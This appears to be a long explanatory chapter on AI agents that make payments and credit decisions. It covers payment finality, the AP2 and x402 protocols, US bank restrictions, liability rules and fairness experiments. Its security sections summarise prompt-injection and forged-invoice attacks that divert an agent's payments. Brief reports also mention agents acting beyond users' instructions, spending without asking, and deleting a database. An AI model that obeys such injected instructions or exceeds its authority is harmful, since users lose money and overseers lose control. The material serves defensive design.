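A company can roll back a change in its own database without anyone's permission, but a payment passes through several organizations, and each can refuse the payment only until its own part is done. Suppose the bill-paying agent has sent $480 to the thief's account, 55120968, and the bookkeeper notices an hour later. Whether the company gets the money back depends largely on which payment system carried it.

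### From instruction to settlement

A payment starts with an instruction, in which the payer, or an agent acting for the payer, names a recipient and an amount. During authorization, the payer's bank checks who sent the instruction, whether the account can cover it and whether any rule forbids it. The banks then exchange the details and work out what each owes, which is called clearing. At settlement, money moves between the banks. A payment is final once the payer's side can no longer take it back without the recipient's agreement. Different systems reach that point at very different times:

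| System | Who can stop a payment beforehand | When it becomes final | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit or debit card | The bank that issued the card, at authorization, or the merchant before it claims the money | Banks settle within days, but many disputes stay possible for about 120 days | The issuer can pull the money back from the merchant's bank |
| ACH, the US system for batches of bank payments | The payer until the bank's cut-off time, or the payer's bank | Usually after one or two business days | The payer's bank can try to reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong account within five banking days, but the account may be empty |
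| Wire transfer | The payer's bank, until it sends the order | When the recipient's bank accepts it, usually the same day | A request that the recipient's bank can refuse |
| Instant payment, such as FedNow in the US | The payer's bank, for a few seconds | Within seconds | A request that the recipient's bank can refuse |
| Stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay at one dollar) on a blockchain | The software that controls the wallet, before it signs | Seconds to minutes later, once the network confirms it | Only the recipient can send it back, though some issuers can freeze tokens |

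Cards give the payer the most protection, partly because every merchant needs an account with a bank or processor that has checked the merchant's identity. A thief with a forged invoice therefore usually asks for a bank transfer.

Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* gives customers few ways to stop a wire once they have ordered it. An order is final, except that consumers have 30 minutes to cancel an international wire and customers can cancel wires scheduled for later. The bank will try to recall a wire on request but accepts no liability if the recall fails. If the name and account number on an order belong to different people, the bank goes by the number, so the bookkeeper's order would still send the money to the thief even if it named the paper supplier.

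When an agent pays on a blockchain, the network checks that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds enough funds. No bank authorizes the payment, so any rule about whom the agent may pay has to apply before the wallet signs.

### The IMF's three layers

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), proposes dividing agent payments into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent interprets a request, such as to buy the latest book on a topic at the best price, compares sellers and drafts a structured payment. In the control layer, fixed rules check the draft against the user's permission, spending limits and sanctions lists, and either authorize it or send it back. The settlement layer executes authorized payments without changing or reinterpreting them.

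They want the control and settlement layers to be deterministic, like the gate rules described earlier. A language model samples its output, so the same prompt can lead to different payments. But most payment law requires that an order can be traced to an instruction from the account holder, and settled payments are hard to reverse. Turning down the model's randomness makes it more predictable but does not guarantee that an auditor could reproduce a particular decision and explain it in legal terms. People still use judgement when they write the rules, and only the execution has to be deterministic.

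This division is a design principle that existing systems do not strictly follow. Davidovic and Tourpe themselves describe a Visa tool that scores bank-to-bank payments for fraud risk and can approve or decline them automatically, which puts a statistical judgement in the control layer. A sensible compromise would let a model's score block a payment that the rules permit but never release one that they forbid. However, rules that permit payments of up to $1,000 to any account will always approve a forged invoice within that limit.

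If thousands of agents running on similar models move money at the same moment, banks can run short of the cash they need to settle the payments, even if each payment is valid. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend kill switches that halt agents' payments before they become final. They warn that a single central switch could fail or become a target for attackers who want to halt payments, so they prefer switches at several points, with graduated responses.

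### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its login standards. AP2 uses a mandate, a signed record of what the user authorized, in place of the agent's claim that the user agreed.

A purchase involves two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider (the company that holds the user's card or account details), the card network and the merchant's payment processor. Each mandate has an open form, which lists conditions, and a closed form, which covers one specific purchase.

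If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. Otherwise they approve open mandates that name the agent's public key, and the agent later signs closed ones with the matching private key. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The screen on which the user approves a mandate must not depend on a language model, and ordinary code must do all the checking.

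The documentation, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, includes an example purchase of a pair of limited-edition sneakers for $199. The user's open Checkout Mandate permits one pair of that exact model from one shop, called Demo Merchant, and expires after an hour. Suppose the user also signs an open Payment Mandate that permits up to $200, only to Demo Merchant and only from one credit card. The purchase then runs as follows:

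1. The agent asks the shop for the sneakers, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the item and price.
2. The agent's software computes a hash of that checkout.
3. The agent writes that hash into both closed mandates and signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the signatures and compares the closed Payment Mandate with the user's conditions. If everything matches, it issues a payment credential for this purchase.
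5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate in the same way and asks its processor to collect the money.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Simplified, the closed Payment Mandate would look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "NivWhuqf...",
  "payee": { "id": "merchant_1", "name": "Demo Merchant" },
  "payment_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": 19900 },
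  "payment_instrument": { "type": "card" }
}
```

The `transaction_id` is the checkout's hash. Because the Checkout Mandate contains the same hash, nobody can attach this payment to another checkout without the mismatch showing. Other substitutions fare differently:

| Substitution | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the payee or amount after the agent signs | The signature no longer matches, so the payment fails |
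| The agent names another payee before signing | The payment fails because the user listed permitted payees, but would pass without that list |
| The agent accepts a price of $249 | The payment fails because of the $200 limit |
| The agent pays in stablecoin instead of by card | The payment fails because the user listed one card, but could pass without that condition |
| The agent buys different shoes from the same shop for $199 | The shop should refuse, but the credential provider sees only a hash of the order |
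| A misleading web page persuades the agent to ask the user for the wrong shoes | Everything passes if the user approves |

The user's protection therefore depends on the conditions the agent drafts for the open mandate. The shop's check on the items is also weaker than the payment checks, because a dishonest shop gains from skipping it. If a shop does skip it, the signed records would still help the user in a dispute.

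AP2 is less suited to the bookkeeper's problem. A mandate gives the payee's identifier, name and sometimes website, but not a bank account number. The merchant's processor has to route the money to the right account, so a thief who changes the payout account at the processor could divert a payment even if its mandate is correct. The documentation also lists payer-initiated bank transfers, which most supplier invoices require, as a planned addition.

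### Card tokens, registered agents and capped wallets

Card networks already replace card numbers with tokens, substitute numbers that a network can restrict or cancel without replacing the card. Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Suite extend this to agents. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, the networks register agents and give them tokens and signatures that distinguish them from malicious bots. An issuer can then refuse one agent's payments while the customer's card keeps working everywhere else. The payment company Stripe lets an agent use a payment method that the customer has approved, but doesn't show the agent the card number.

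Registration shows which agent sent a payment but not whether an email deceived the agent into sending it. A registered agent could use a valid token to pay a dishonest merchant.

A prepaid wallet enforces a spending budget by holding only the money that the agent may use. An agent that cannot refill a $500 wallet can lose at most $500. Robinhood, a brokerage firm, keeps the money for agents in separate accounts with spending limits and a kill switch, while the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Newer standards for blockchain wallets can also restrict recipients, limit how fast an agent spends and require approval for some payments. Spending limits have to cover running totals as well as single payments.

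### Paying by web request with x402

Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay for a web service as part of the request. It uses HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", a part of the web's basic protocol that went almost unused for decades:

1. The agent requests something, such as a page of market data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and payment details.
3. The agent's wallet signs a stablecoin payment for that amount.
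4. The agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
5. The server usually passes the payment to a facilitator, a company that verifies it and settles it on a blockchain, and then sends the data.

*Hardening x402* (2026) puts the x402 protocol's volume at an estimated $600 million a year as of early 2026. That is tiny next to card payments, but agents can already make x402 payments without a person's approval. The protocol does not require a bank to authorize each payment, so stopping one depends mostly on the wallet's own rules.

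A seller can also go unpaid if its server sends the data after the facilitator verifies the payment but before settlement, because the buyer can empty the wallet in between. Buyers' privacy is at risk too, because each request carries a web address, a description and a reason in readable text. An agent could write a customer's name or social security number into any of them, and both the seller and the facilitator would receive it before settlement.

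### Security tests

In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), Aviv, Gandh and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 v0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying it. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own and carried out five attacks that together covered all eight threats.

Their risk score averages two ratings, one for the severity of the flaw as ordinary software security measures it and one for how much the agent's autonomy makes it worse. They then reduce the average by 3% because nobody had yet observed the attacks in real use. For false information that reaches the agent before anyone signs, the calculation is

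(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2,

just inside the high band, which begins at 7.0. Half a point less on the second rating would make it a medium risk. The scores are expert judgements about severity and give no indication of how often an attack would succeed. The demonstrations are more persuasive, since they show that valid signatures can sit on a purchase the user never wanted.

How a company deploys AP2 can increase the risk. If the shopping agent and the merchant's agent use the same MCP server, a compromised server can influence the product data on one side and the price on the other. In a marketplace, the user may sign a mandate that names the marketplace while a seller they don't know supplies the goods.

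Replay, in which someone presents an old mandate again, scored 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several agents that could present it at the same time. Under the specification, a shopping agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the agent cannot be the only one enforcing this rule. The credential provider and merchant must keep their own records of used mandates.

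*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found 14 vulnerabilities in AP2's v0.2.0 sample code. It confirmed one on a running merchant server, which answered a client that had not logged in, and inferred the rest from the code. Sample code is a poor guide to what a bank would deploy, although developers often copy it. The paper attributes three of the flaws to the specification, including unenforced payee constraints. This seems inconsistent with the specification's text, which requires verifiers to check every constraint in an open mandate. The gap may be that the specification doesn't require a mandate to include a payee constraint.

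*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had already exposed the larger weakness with an attack on AP2's first version. It found that mandates give strong guarantees about which payment goes through but do not constrain how the agent chooses it. Prompt injection exploits this gap, which a signature cannot close.

In *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out eight security rules for x402 facilitators and built a tool to test 15 major facilitators, which serve over 60,000 sellers and 360,000 buyers. They also analysed more than 119 million transactions on the Base and Solana blockchains. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) concludes that the protocol is "not yet fully secure by construction".

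### Documented losses

Confirmed losses from agents' payments are scarce. In one case, a Washington Post journalist's OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking first. Callsign, which sells fraud-prevention software to banks, reports in *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* that the security firm Zscaler found live campaigns hiding instructions in web pages. It also reports that attackers got 4 of 26 models to make payments in controlled tests, but these tests do not show that any customer lost money.

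Such warnings often come with totals for all fraud, like the $12.5 billion that US consumers reported losing in 2024, which don't separate out payments by agents. Victims also may not know an agent was involved, so the short list of cases is weak evidence that losses are rare.

### What US banks did in October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that major US banks had found unauthorized AI agents inside customers' accounts. Some agents had contacted bank call centres, and some appeared to act beyond what their users had asked. One executive told Axios that banks struggle to tell an authorized agent from one that has "gone rogue", according to The New Republic's *AI Bots Are Accessing People's Bank Accounts Unprompted*.

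"Unauthorized" mostly meant without the banks' permission, and in many cases the customers had given the agents their passwords. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that a banking source warned Reuters that such activity isn't automatically unauthorized if the customer shared the login. Reuters' sources confirmed that banks were blocking agents, but the claim that agents exceeded their instructions came from Axios.

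The banks' own statements are narrower than the headlines:

| Institution | What it said | What press reports added |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Chief executive Jamie Dimon said on 13 October that outside agents may not act inside customer accounts, and a spokesperson confirmed it | Axios named it among the banks responding to agents in accounts |
| Citigroup | It does not permit outside agents to log in to accounts or transact on its digital platforms | Axios listed it among the banks restricting agents |
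| Bank of America | It is limiting agents' access to deposits and wants a person to approve money leaving an account | The Financial Times and Axios also reported restrictions |
| Morgan Stanley | A spokesperson had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms" | Axios and Reuters reported that it had begun blocking agents |
| Wells Fargo | New terms let it treat an AI tool's requests as the customer's own and block some tools | Axios named it among the banks responding |
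| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorized agents, in the "tens and twenties" each week | The bank's own figures suggest that few customers use agents this way |

Dimon spoke nine days before the Axios report, so the report did not prompt JPMorgan's policy. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) attributes the timing to the launch of Meta's Muse, a personal assistant that can act for its user. The article's text gives the number of banks with a hard block as four, but its table lists three and shows Wells Fargo as allowing agents at the customer's own risk.

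Most of these banks still let customers share balances through approved services such as Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. Schwab is building connections that would let an agent read balances and do research but not move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that Schwab's permissions will set this limit, since MCP does not make connections read-only by itself.

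Banks have a financial reason, as well as security, to keep agents out. Agents could move idle money from checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% on average, into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that it would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year to pay 3% on their interest-free deposits. Blocking agents would protect that income even if agents were perfectly safe, so the restrictions are weak evidence of how dangerous agents are.

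### Who bears the loss in the United States

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, is the main rule for consumers' bank accounts. If a thief steals a bank card or password, a consumer who reports the theft within two business days of learning of it owes at most $50. Reporting later can raise this limit to $500, and a consumer who does not report a fraudulent transfer on a statement for more than 60 days can be liable for later ones.

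These limits apply only to unauthorized transfers. Under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer gave the password to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even when that person, such as a relative or co-worker, exceeds the authority given. For this reason, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, says that the limits may not apply when agents are involved.

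Regulation E's exclusion for transfers made by a person the consumer gave access to is hard to apply to software. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, so an agent is not one, although the company that runs it may be. Suppose a thief's web page uses prompt injection to make a consumer's agent send $480. If the agent's provider is treated as having made the transfer, the consumer bears the loss because they gave the provider the password. If the thief is treated as having made it by fraud, the bank bears most of the loss because the consumer never gave the thief anything. Both readings seem arguable, and the answer could depend on the details of who controlled the agent.

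Banks are trying to settle by contract whether a customer has authorized an agent's transfers. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 will treat a customer who gives an agent access as authorizing everything it does. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat a tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer. But the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers sign away their rights under it, so such a clause should not change the result if a court finds that a transfer was unauthorized under the Act.

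Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which caps a consumer's liability for unauthorized use at $50. Here too, use by someone with the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority does not count as unauthorized. Under the regulation's commentary, the cardholder is liable when someone they allowed to use the card spends more than agreed. A consumer whose agent bought the wrong book would therefore probably owe the charge, though they could still dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or differed from the order.

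The paper supplier's customer is a company, so neither of these protections normally helps it. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, covers wires and other business transfers. If the bank and customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer must usually pay for the order even if nobody at the company authorized it. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the fraud did not come through its own staff, systems or other sources it controlled. That would be very hard to prove if an agent had read a forged email on the company's computer.

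Article 4A also generally lets the recipient's bank rely on the account number unless it knows that the number and name belong to different people. The bill-paying company would probably lose the whole $480 and have to try to recover it from the thief, or perhaps from the agent's vendor.

### The position in the EU and UK

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which a newer regulation is due to replace, lets a licensed payment initiation provider start a transfer from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. If the customer did not authorize the payment, the bank normally refunds it first and recovers the money from the provider when the provider is at fault. A customer who lets an unlicensed agent log in with a shared password may lose the refund if sharing the password counts as gross negligence.

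The directive also has a rule that resembles a closed mandate. For most online payments, the customer's authentication must be tied to a specific amount and payee, so a code for $480 to one account does not work for another amount or account. The rule has exceptions, including payments to payees on the customer's trusted list. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area must also check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before a transfer. A forged invoice would usually produce a mismatch warning, but this helps the company only if its runtime passes the warning to the bookkeeper instead of letting the agent dismiss it.

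In the UK, banks must reimburse up to £85,000 per claim to victims of authorized push payment fraud, in which a thief tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, so a small UK firm deceived by a forged invoice could recover far more than a similar US firm. The rules were written for cases in which the thief deceives the customer, and it is unclear whether a claim would succeed if the thief deceived only the customer's AI agent.

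### Payment networks as a control on agents

The controls described so far protect the person whose money the agent spends. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, proposes using payment systems to restrain agents themselves. An agent with money can hire people, buy computing power and pay for services it could not otherwise use. Payments can be counted, pass through a few large organizations and are easy to block, which is why governments already use banks to enforce sanctions and money-laundering laws. If agents come to depend on networks such as Visa or SWIFT (the messaging system between banks), withdrawing their access could work as a kill switch.

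Denton suggests a two-tier system that leaves people's payments alone but restricts payments by agents. Agents' wallets could be subject to registration, limits on purpose and value, and reviews of unusual activity. Authorities could also arrange in advance to cut agents off in an emergency. He finds this attractive partly because governments could relax the limits if the fears prove exaggerated.

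Controlling funds transfers prevents less than Denton implies when he writes that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and the one that deleted PocketOS's database did not need to pay anyone.

Cryptocurrency is the objection he takes most seriously. He replies that most economic activity still runs through regulated finance, that agents need exchanges to turn tokens into ordinary money, and that even decentralized networks tend to develop central nodes. The growth of x402 supports part of this, because facilitators handle payments for many sellers at once and a regulator could impose rules on the largest. But an agent can send stablecoins to a seller without a facilitator, and it doesn't need ordinary money if the seller of computing power accepts tokens. An issuer that can freeze tokens would then be the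 more effective control point.

Shared passwords are a more immediate problem, because a two-tier system has to identify which payments come from agents, and an agent that logs in with the customer's password is placed in the human tier. Schwab's count covers only the agents it detected. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy for its agent to identify itself, but a malicious agent would have no reason to use it.

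Banks could look harder for disguised agents, but they would also block some people. Suppose a bank receives 10 million logins a day, of which 10,000 come from agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents but wrongly flags one human login in 1,000. It would stop 9,000 agents and about 10,000 people. Customers who use assistive software, or whose relatives help them with their accounts, would probably be wrongly flagged more often than others.

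A separate credential for each agent would avoid much of this, because the bank could limit or cancel it without locking out the customer. In the United States, the rules for such access remain unsettled. A court blocked enforcement of the federal open banking rule, which would have required banks to share account data through secure connections, and in August 2026 the consumer finance regulator sent a revised proposal for White House review. The original rule covers reading data, and the banks' approved connections do not allow payments. A customer who wants an agent to pay bills from an ordinary bank account may therefore still have to share a password, the form of access banks find hardest to police.

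## Credit decisions

A diverted payment leaves a hole in the company's bank balance. A refused loan may change only one row in the lender's database:

```sql
UPDATE applications SET status = 'declined' WHERE id = 30417;
```

A clerk can reverse a mistaken denial in seconds, and the database will look as it did before. But that doesn't undo the harm to an applicant who got the denial letter and then gave up the car they meant to buy or borrowed from a more expensive lender. A wrong interest rate is even harder to notice. If an agent offers 14% instead of 11% on a $10,000 loan over three years, the borrower pays about $518 more, and nothing in the lender's records looks like an error.

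### From application to funding

Suppose an agent handles that $10,000 application from start to finish:

| Stage | What the agent can do | What changes outside the agent | Where a check fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | Order a credit report, read payslips, ask for documents | The inquiry appears on the applicant's credit file | A credential for this applicant's records only, and code that compares extracted figures with the documents |
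| Score | Call a scoring model | Nothing yet | A fixed model version and a record of its inputs |
| Recommendation | Propose a refusal, an approval or a price, with reasons | Nothing until somebody acts on it | Code that compares the reasons with the factors the model scored |
| Decision | Write "approved" or "declined" | One row, which the lender can restore | Fixed cut-offs, with a person for borderline cases |
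| Notice | Send the letter | The applicant learns the result and may act on it | A queue that holds the letter until the checks finish |
| Funding | Send the money | A payment leaves the lender | The payment controls described in the previous section |

Lenders usually calculate credit scores with a conventional statistical model. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that language models typically predict defaults less well than conventional models from data in tables, but can extract useful facts from free text. It therefore makes sense for the language model to collect and summarize information while another program calculates the risk.

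Tiwari (2026) built CredWise, a prototype in which a conventional model estimates each applicant's probability of default, and other components list the factors behind the estimate, find the relevant passage of the lending policy and query past loans. An agent routes requests between them, and it chose the right route in 43 of 45 test cases. A person makes the final decision. On 2018 loans that the model had not trained on, its raw estimates differed from actual default rates by about 29 percentage points on average, and a correction reduced this to about 6. CredWise flags anyone with an estimated risk of 23% or more, so the uncorrected estimates would have put many applicants on the wrong side of that threshold.

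A credit refusal takes effect in two steps. The first is a database write, which the lender can reverse on its own. The second is a letter to the applicant, which, like the rental firm's cancellation email, cannot be undone once sent. The best place for a check is between the two steps. A US lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, so it can hold a refusal for days while software or a person reviews it.

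### Four levels of authority

The same agent needs much more documentation if it can refuse a loan than if it only summarizes a file. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels of authority and argues that a lender should grant only as much as its records can later justify. For the $10,000 loan, they would work roughly like this:

| Level | What the agent does | Who decides | What the lender has to keep |
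|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves and summarizes credit data | A loan officer | The source documents, so that someone can find what the summary left out |
| Recommend | Proposes a decision or terms | A loan officer, who may follow the proposal | Also the proposal, its reasons and what the officer checked |
| Act with approval | Issues terms that an officer approved | The officer, at the moment of approval | Also the exact terms the officer approved and the terms that went out |
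| Act alone | Approves, denies or sets the price | Nobody, before the letter goes out | Everything needed to run the decision again: model version, inputs, tool results and cut-offs |

Han calls any shortfall the "verifiability gap":

gap = max(0, evidence the authority requires − evidence the lender kept)

Fairness is separate from record-keeping, because a lender may have perfect records of a biased decision or be unable to prove how it treated an applicant fairly.

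One of Han's experiments shows how easily a lender can lose the ability to explain a denial. It used real home-equity credit applications and a simple statistical model, not a language model. The system approved applicants with an estimated risk below 0.45, referred those between 0.45 and 0.55 to a person, and denied the rest. Han then refitted the model on more data, as lenders routinely do. Overall accuracy barely changed, but 23 of 1,937 decisions were different. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which turned a denial into a referral. An auditor with only the new model could not reproduce the denial, and any explanation from the new model would concern a decision the lender never made. Keeping the old model solved the problem.

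Lenders that rent a language model often can't keep using an older version. Han ran 32 invented finance cases, some of them loan applications, through four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release matched the first on every case, but the third and fourth each changed three of the 32 verdicts to more cautious ones. Users of Claude Opus 5 also can't use the setting that makes a model's output less random, which auditors would want when they rerun a decision. These lenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines or give the agent less authority.

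An agent can give consistent answers without distinguishing between applicants. On 32 real applications, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters and randomness turned off gave identical output every time and approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the earlier statistical model had denied. A chain of 50 agents built on the same model denied 30 of the 32. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the chain referred 30 of the 32 to a person. A bank would probably use a far larger model, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents' judgement. But they show why a lender should check that an agent's decisions vary with the applicants before treating repeatability as a good sign.

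Even an agent that only assists can affect the result. In one of Han's examples, an agent summarizes an applicant's file for a second agent and leaves out part of the income, which no later step can recover. According to Han, the US banking regulators' revised guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, does not cover generative or agentic AI, so banks cannot use it to determine how much evidence each level requires.

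### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B, prohibits discrimination in lending. A lender that takes an "adverse action", such as refusing credit, must give the applicant the specific reasons or notice of the right to ask for them.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of this rule, requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without explaining why it counted against the applicant. If the lender uses a scoring system, one accepted method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who narrowly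 passed. If those people averaged 30 points for low card balances and this applicant got 10, card balances would probably be among the reasons.

An agent that combines a score with its own reading of the file has to keep track of which part led to the refusal:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the score | The factors in the score |
| The applicant passed the score, and a review of the file then led to a refusal | The factors in that review |
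| The score fell in a middle band, and a review then led to a refusal | Both |
| One fact triggers automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy | That fact |

Ordinary software can check part of this before the letter goes out. If the notice gives "insufficient income" as the reason but income was not among the recorded factors, a gate can hold the letter. The gate cannot establish that a language model's stated reason was the one that changed its answer. For reviews by judgement, the CFPB's comment refers to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", which fits poorly when an agent acts alone. Han's experiment suggests a better test. Han took the applicant whom the old model had denied and altered three factors one at a time. Each change turned the denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. A lender could do the same with an agent by rerunning it on the altered file,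 if the lender still has the same model.

The CFPB had published two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 covered decisions based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) explained that lenders using AI may not rely on the CFPB's sample checklists of reasons when the listed reasons don't match the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, but the regulation they interpreted still requires specific and accurate reasons.

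### What changed in Regulation B in 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, removed the "effects test" and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. Under the effects test, a practice that was neutral on its face could be unlawful if it disproportionately hurt a protected group and the lender could not justify it. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The CFPB lists no change to the duty to give reasons.

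The amended regulation took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations had sued in May, arguing that the Act does permit disparate-impact claims. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The publication expects appeals, possibly to the Supreme Court.

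The Fair Housing Act also protects mortgage applicants. The plaintiffs point out that the Supreme Court has read the act to allow disparate-impact claims, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). An agent's rule for home loans can therefore be open to a challenge that would now fail against the same rule for car loans.

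### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such a decision if a contract with the applicant makes it necessary, if the law authorizes it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can demand that a person intervene and can contest the result. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token sign-off and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

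In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to credit scoring, which comes before the loan decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an agent that only recommends under Han's levels may legally be making the decision if the officers nearly always follow its recommendations.

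In February 2025, the court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on the explanation a person is owed after an automated credit check. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of such a check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not suffice. It suggested telling the person how a change in their data would have altered the outcome. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must disclose them to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. A lender whose agent is built on a rented language model would struggle to meet this standard unless it had run tests like Han's.

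The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Lenders will have to keep logs, assign trained people who can override the system, and assess its effect on people's rights before first use. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delays these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the GDPR is the main EU-wide checkpoint for automated refusals.

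### Experiments with language models as lenders

Researchers test for discrimination by sending a model pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's group. The method comes from a 2004 study in which economists sent employers matching résumés under different names.

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but wrote in their own capacity, created 1,500 such pairs for mortgages. Each pair had the same income, loan, credit score and location, but one name was typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. Google's Gemma-3-12B, which had to answer "approve" or "deny", approved 27.27% of one group and 27.13% of the other, not a meaningful difference.

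They then measured the average difference between the model's internal activity for Black and white names at each layer (processing step). This difference grew through nearly all of the layers. Adding it back in at a middle layer reversed nearly all of the affected decisions. This worked mainly in one direction, which was opposite for Gemma and Qwen2.5, another open-weight model. The added signal was between 5 and 40 times the natural difference, so the result does not mean that ordinary applicants are at risk from it. More worrying for a lender, a second model rewrote the prompt until Gemma disfavoured applicants with Black names, without openly asking for bias. Retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's billions of parameters had a similar effect. A lender that passes one fairness test therefore needs another after it changes the prompt or adapts the model.

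Other experiments did find unequal results. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested several open models on applicants who differed only in a racial indicator. On average, minority applicants were less likely to be approved or got worse terms, and the gaps were larger than those in historical lending data. A correction method cut the average gap between white and Black applicants by about a third, and by up to 70% in the worst cases.

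Bias can also run the other way. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) uses three prompts, one of which asks the model to rate a $10,000 loan application from 0 to 100. The applicant always earns $50,000, has a credit score of 680 and has missed no payments in five years. Only the labels for age, race, gender, citizenship and education change, which gives 32 possible applicants. The title gives the overall result for the three kinds of application. Education may be relevant to a lending decision, but race and gender must not count. The explicit labels also make the test artificial, because few lenders would put an applicant's race in the prompt.

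These results suggest that the size and direction of bias depend on the model and on how the applicant's group is indicated. A lender can't assume that a bias measured in one model will appear in the next, so a fixed adjustment could make the bias worse.

Agents can also treat applicants unequally before the decision. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulated 24,000 credit cases with teams of agents acting as credit analyst, risk officer and borrower advocate. The gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants ranged from −1.8 to +3.7 percentage points across four combinations of model and loan type. Minority applicants also received between 0.01 and 3.18 points more investigation. The upper figure is small, but extra questions delay a loan, and an applicant who cannot answer them may be refused for an incomplete file. *AgentFairBench* (2026) measures requests for information separately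 because a test that records only a single answer from the model cannot detect them.

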